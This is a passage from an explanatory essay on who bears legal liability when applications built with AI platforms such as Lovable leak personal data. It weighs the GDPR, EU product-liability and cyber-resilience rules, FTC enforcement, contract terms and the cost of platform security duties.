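| UK and California password laws | No | No | No | No |

Of these laws, only the GDPR clearly gives all the parents a claim for the leak in this example, and that claim is clearest against the tutor. She is also the person least able to discover the open table or explain how it came to be open.

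### Enforcement so far

No lawsuit or regulator's decision over a leak from an AI-built application appears to have attracted wide attention, although a small settlement or a complaint to a local authority could easily go unnoticed. Users sued the app Tea within days of its 2025 breach, but nobody has produced evidence that AI built it.

In the United States, a platform's advertising may be easier to challenge than its defaults. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about security. In 2025 it accused the web host GoDaddy of doing so and of failing to secure its hosting service. That case concerned GoDaddy's own systems, not settings that customers had left open. But a company adds to its legal risk when it assures novices that their sites will be secure, as Lovable did in 2025.

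### Whether contracts already settle the matter

Platforms can argue that their contracts already assign this responsibility to customers. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* still lists the Lovable vulnerability as disputed on the grounds that customers accept it. There is a practical case for such terms, since a company responsible for every customer's choices would charge much more or turn away risky businesses such as clinics.

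These terms can settle how the tutor and the platform divide the cost of a claim, but the parents never agreed to them. Under the GDPR, a contract between a controller and a processor doesn't remove the parents' right to compensation. The Product Liability Directive forbids contract terms that exclude liability to the injured person. The Cyber Resilience Act allows parties to agree on something other than a secure default, but only for tailor-made products. That suggests two businesses discussing a particular product, which is very different from millions of people accepting standard terms with a click. A contract also works best when the person taking on a risk can judge it, and the tutor, unlike a bank's engineers, can't.

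### What duties on platforms would cost

A more serious objection comes from small developers, who say they can't afford to comply with security rules. Ron Elemans, quoted in Tsai's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), calls the coming requirements "extremely heavy". He complains that an app maker must provide free security updates for at least five years, and that the period starts again whenever someone buys the same version. According to Orrick's account of the guidance, a substantial modification requires the maker to reassess the support period but doesn't automatically restart it, which eases a related worry. But opposition has continued, and in November a German press release, *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) verschlanken / Mittelständische Unternehmen entlasten* (2026), called for a slimmer act to relieve mid-sized companies.

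The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act places fewer duties on open-source and hobby projects than on commercial products. Orrick explains that the manufacturer's duties generally don't apply to open-source software if its maker gives it away and doesn't make money from it in other ways. A donation link doesn't change that. A company that offers free and paid versions has lighter "steward" duties for the free one, and the act exempts stewards from its fines. An individual who offers a free version is outside the act entirely.

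However, the exemptions require openly shared source code, so someone who builds a free phone app with AI and keeps the code private can't use them. The app may still fall outside the act if it is not part of any commercial activity, but the tutor's app would be part of one.

A new duty to check every site would require hosted platforms to spend money on free-plan customers, who pay nothing. Lovable's customers may publish roughly 135,000 new sites a week. At hypothetical prices of ten cents for a quick scan and five dollars for a thorough audit, checking each new site once would cost about $700,000 a year with scans or $35 million with audits. Lovable, which raised $400 million in 2026, could easily afford the scans, but the cost of audits might lead it to restrict its free plan.

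Closing a default costs less than either, since the platform makes the change once. The platform must then deal with pages that stop working and customers who need help, which Supabase took on voluntarily. An argument based on free plans is therefore much stronger against compulsory audits than against compulsory closed defaults.

Lawmakers could also exempt small hosts with a size threshold, as NIS2 does. A duty on medium-sized and larger companies would almost certainly cover Supabase and Lovable but not a student who runs a free backend for friends. It would also exempt a small commercial host that ships an insecure template to thousands of customers, unless the threshold counted users as well as staff and revenue.
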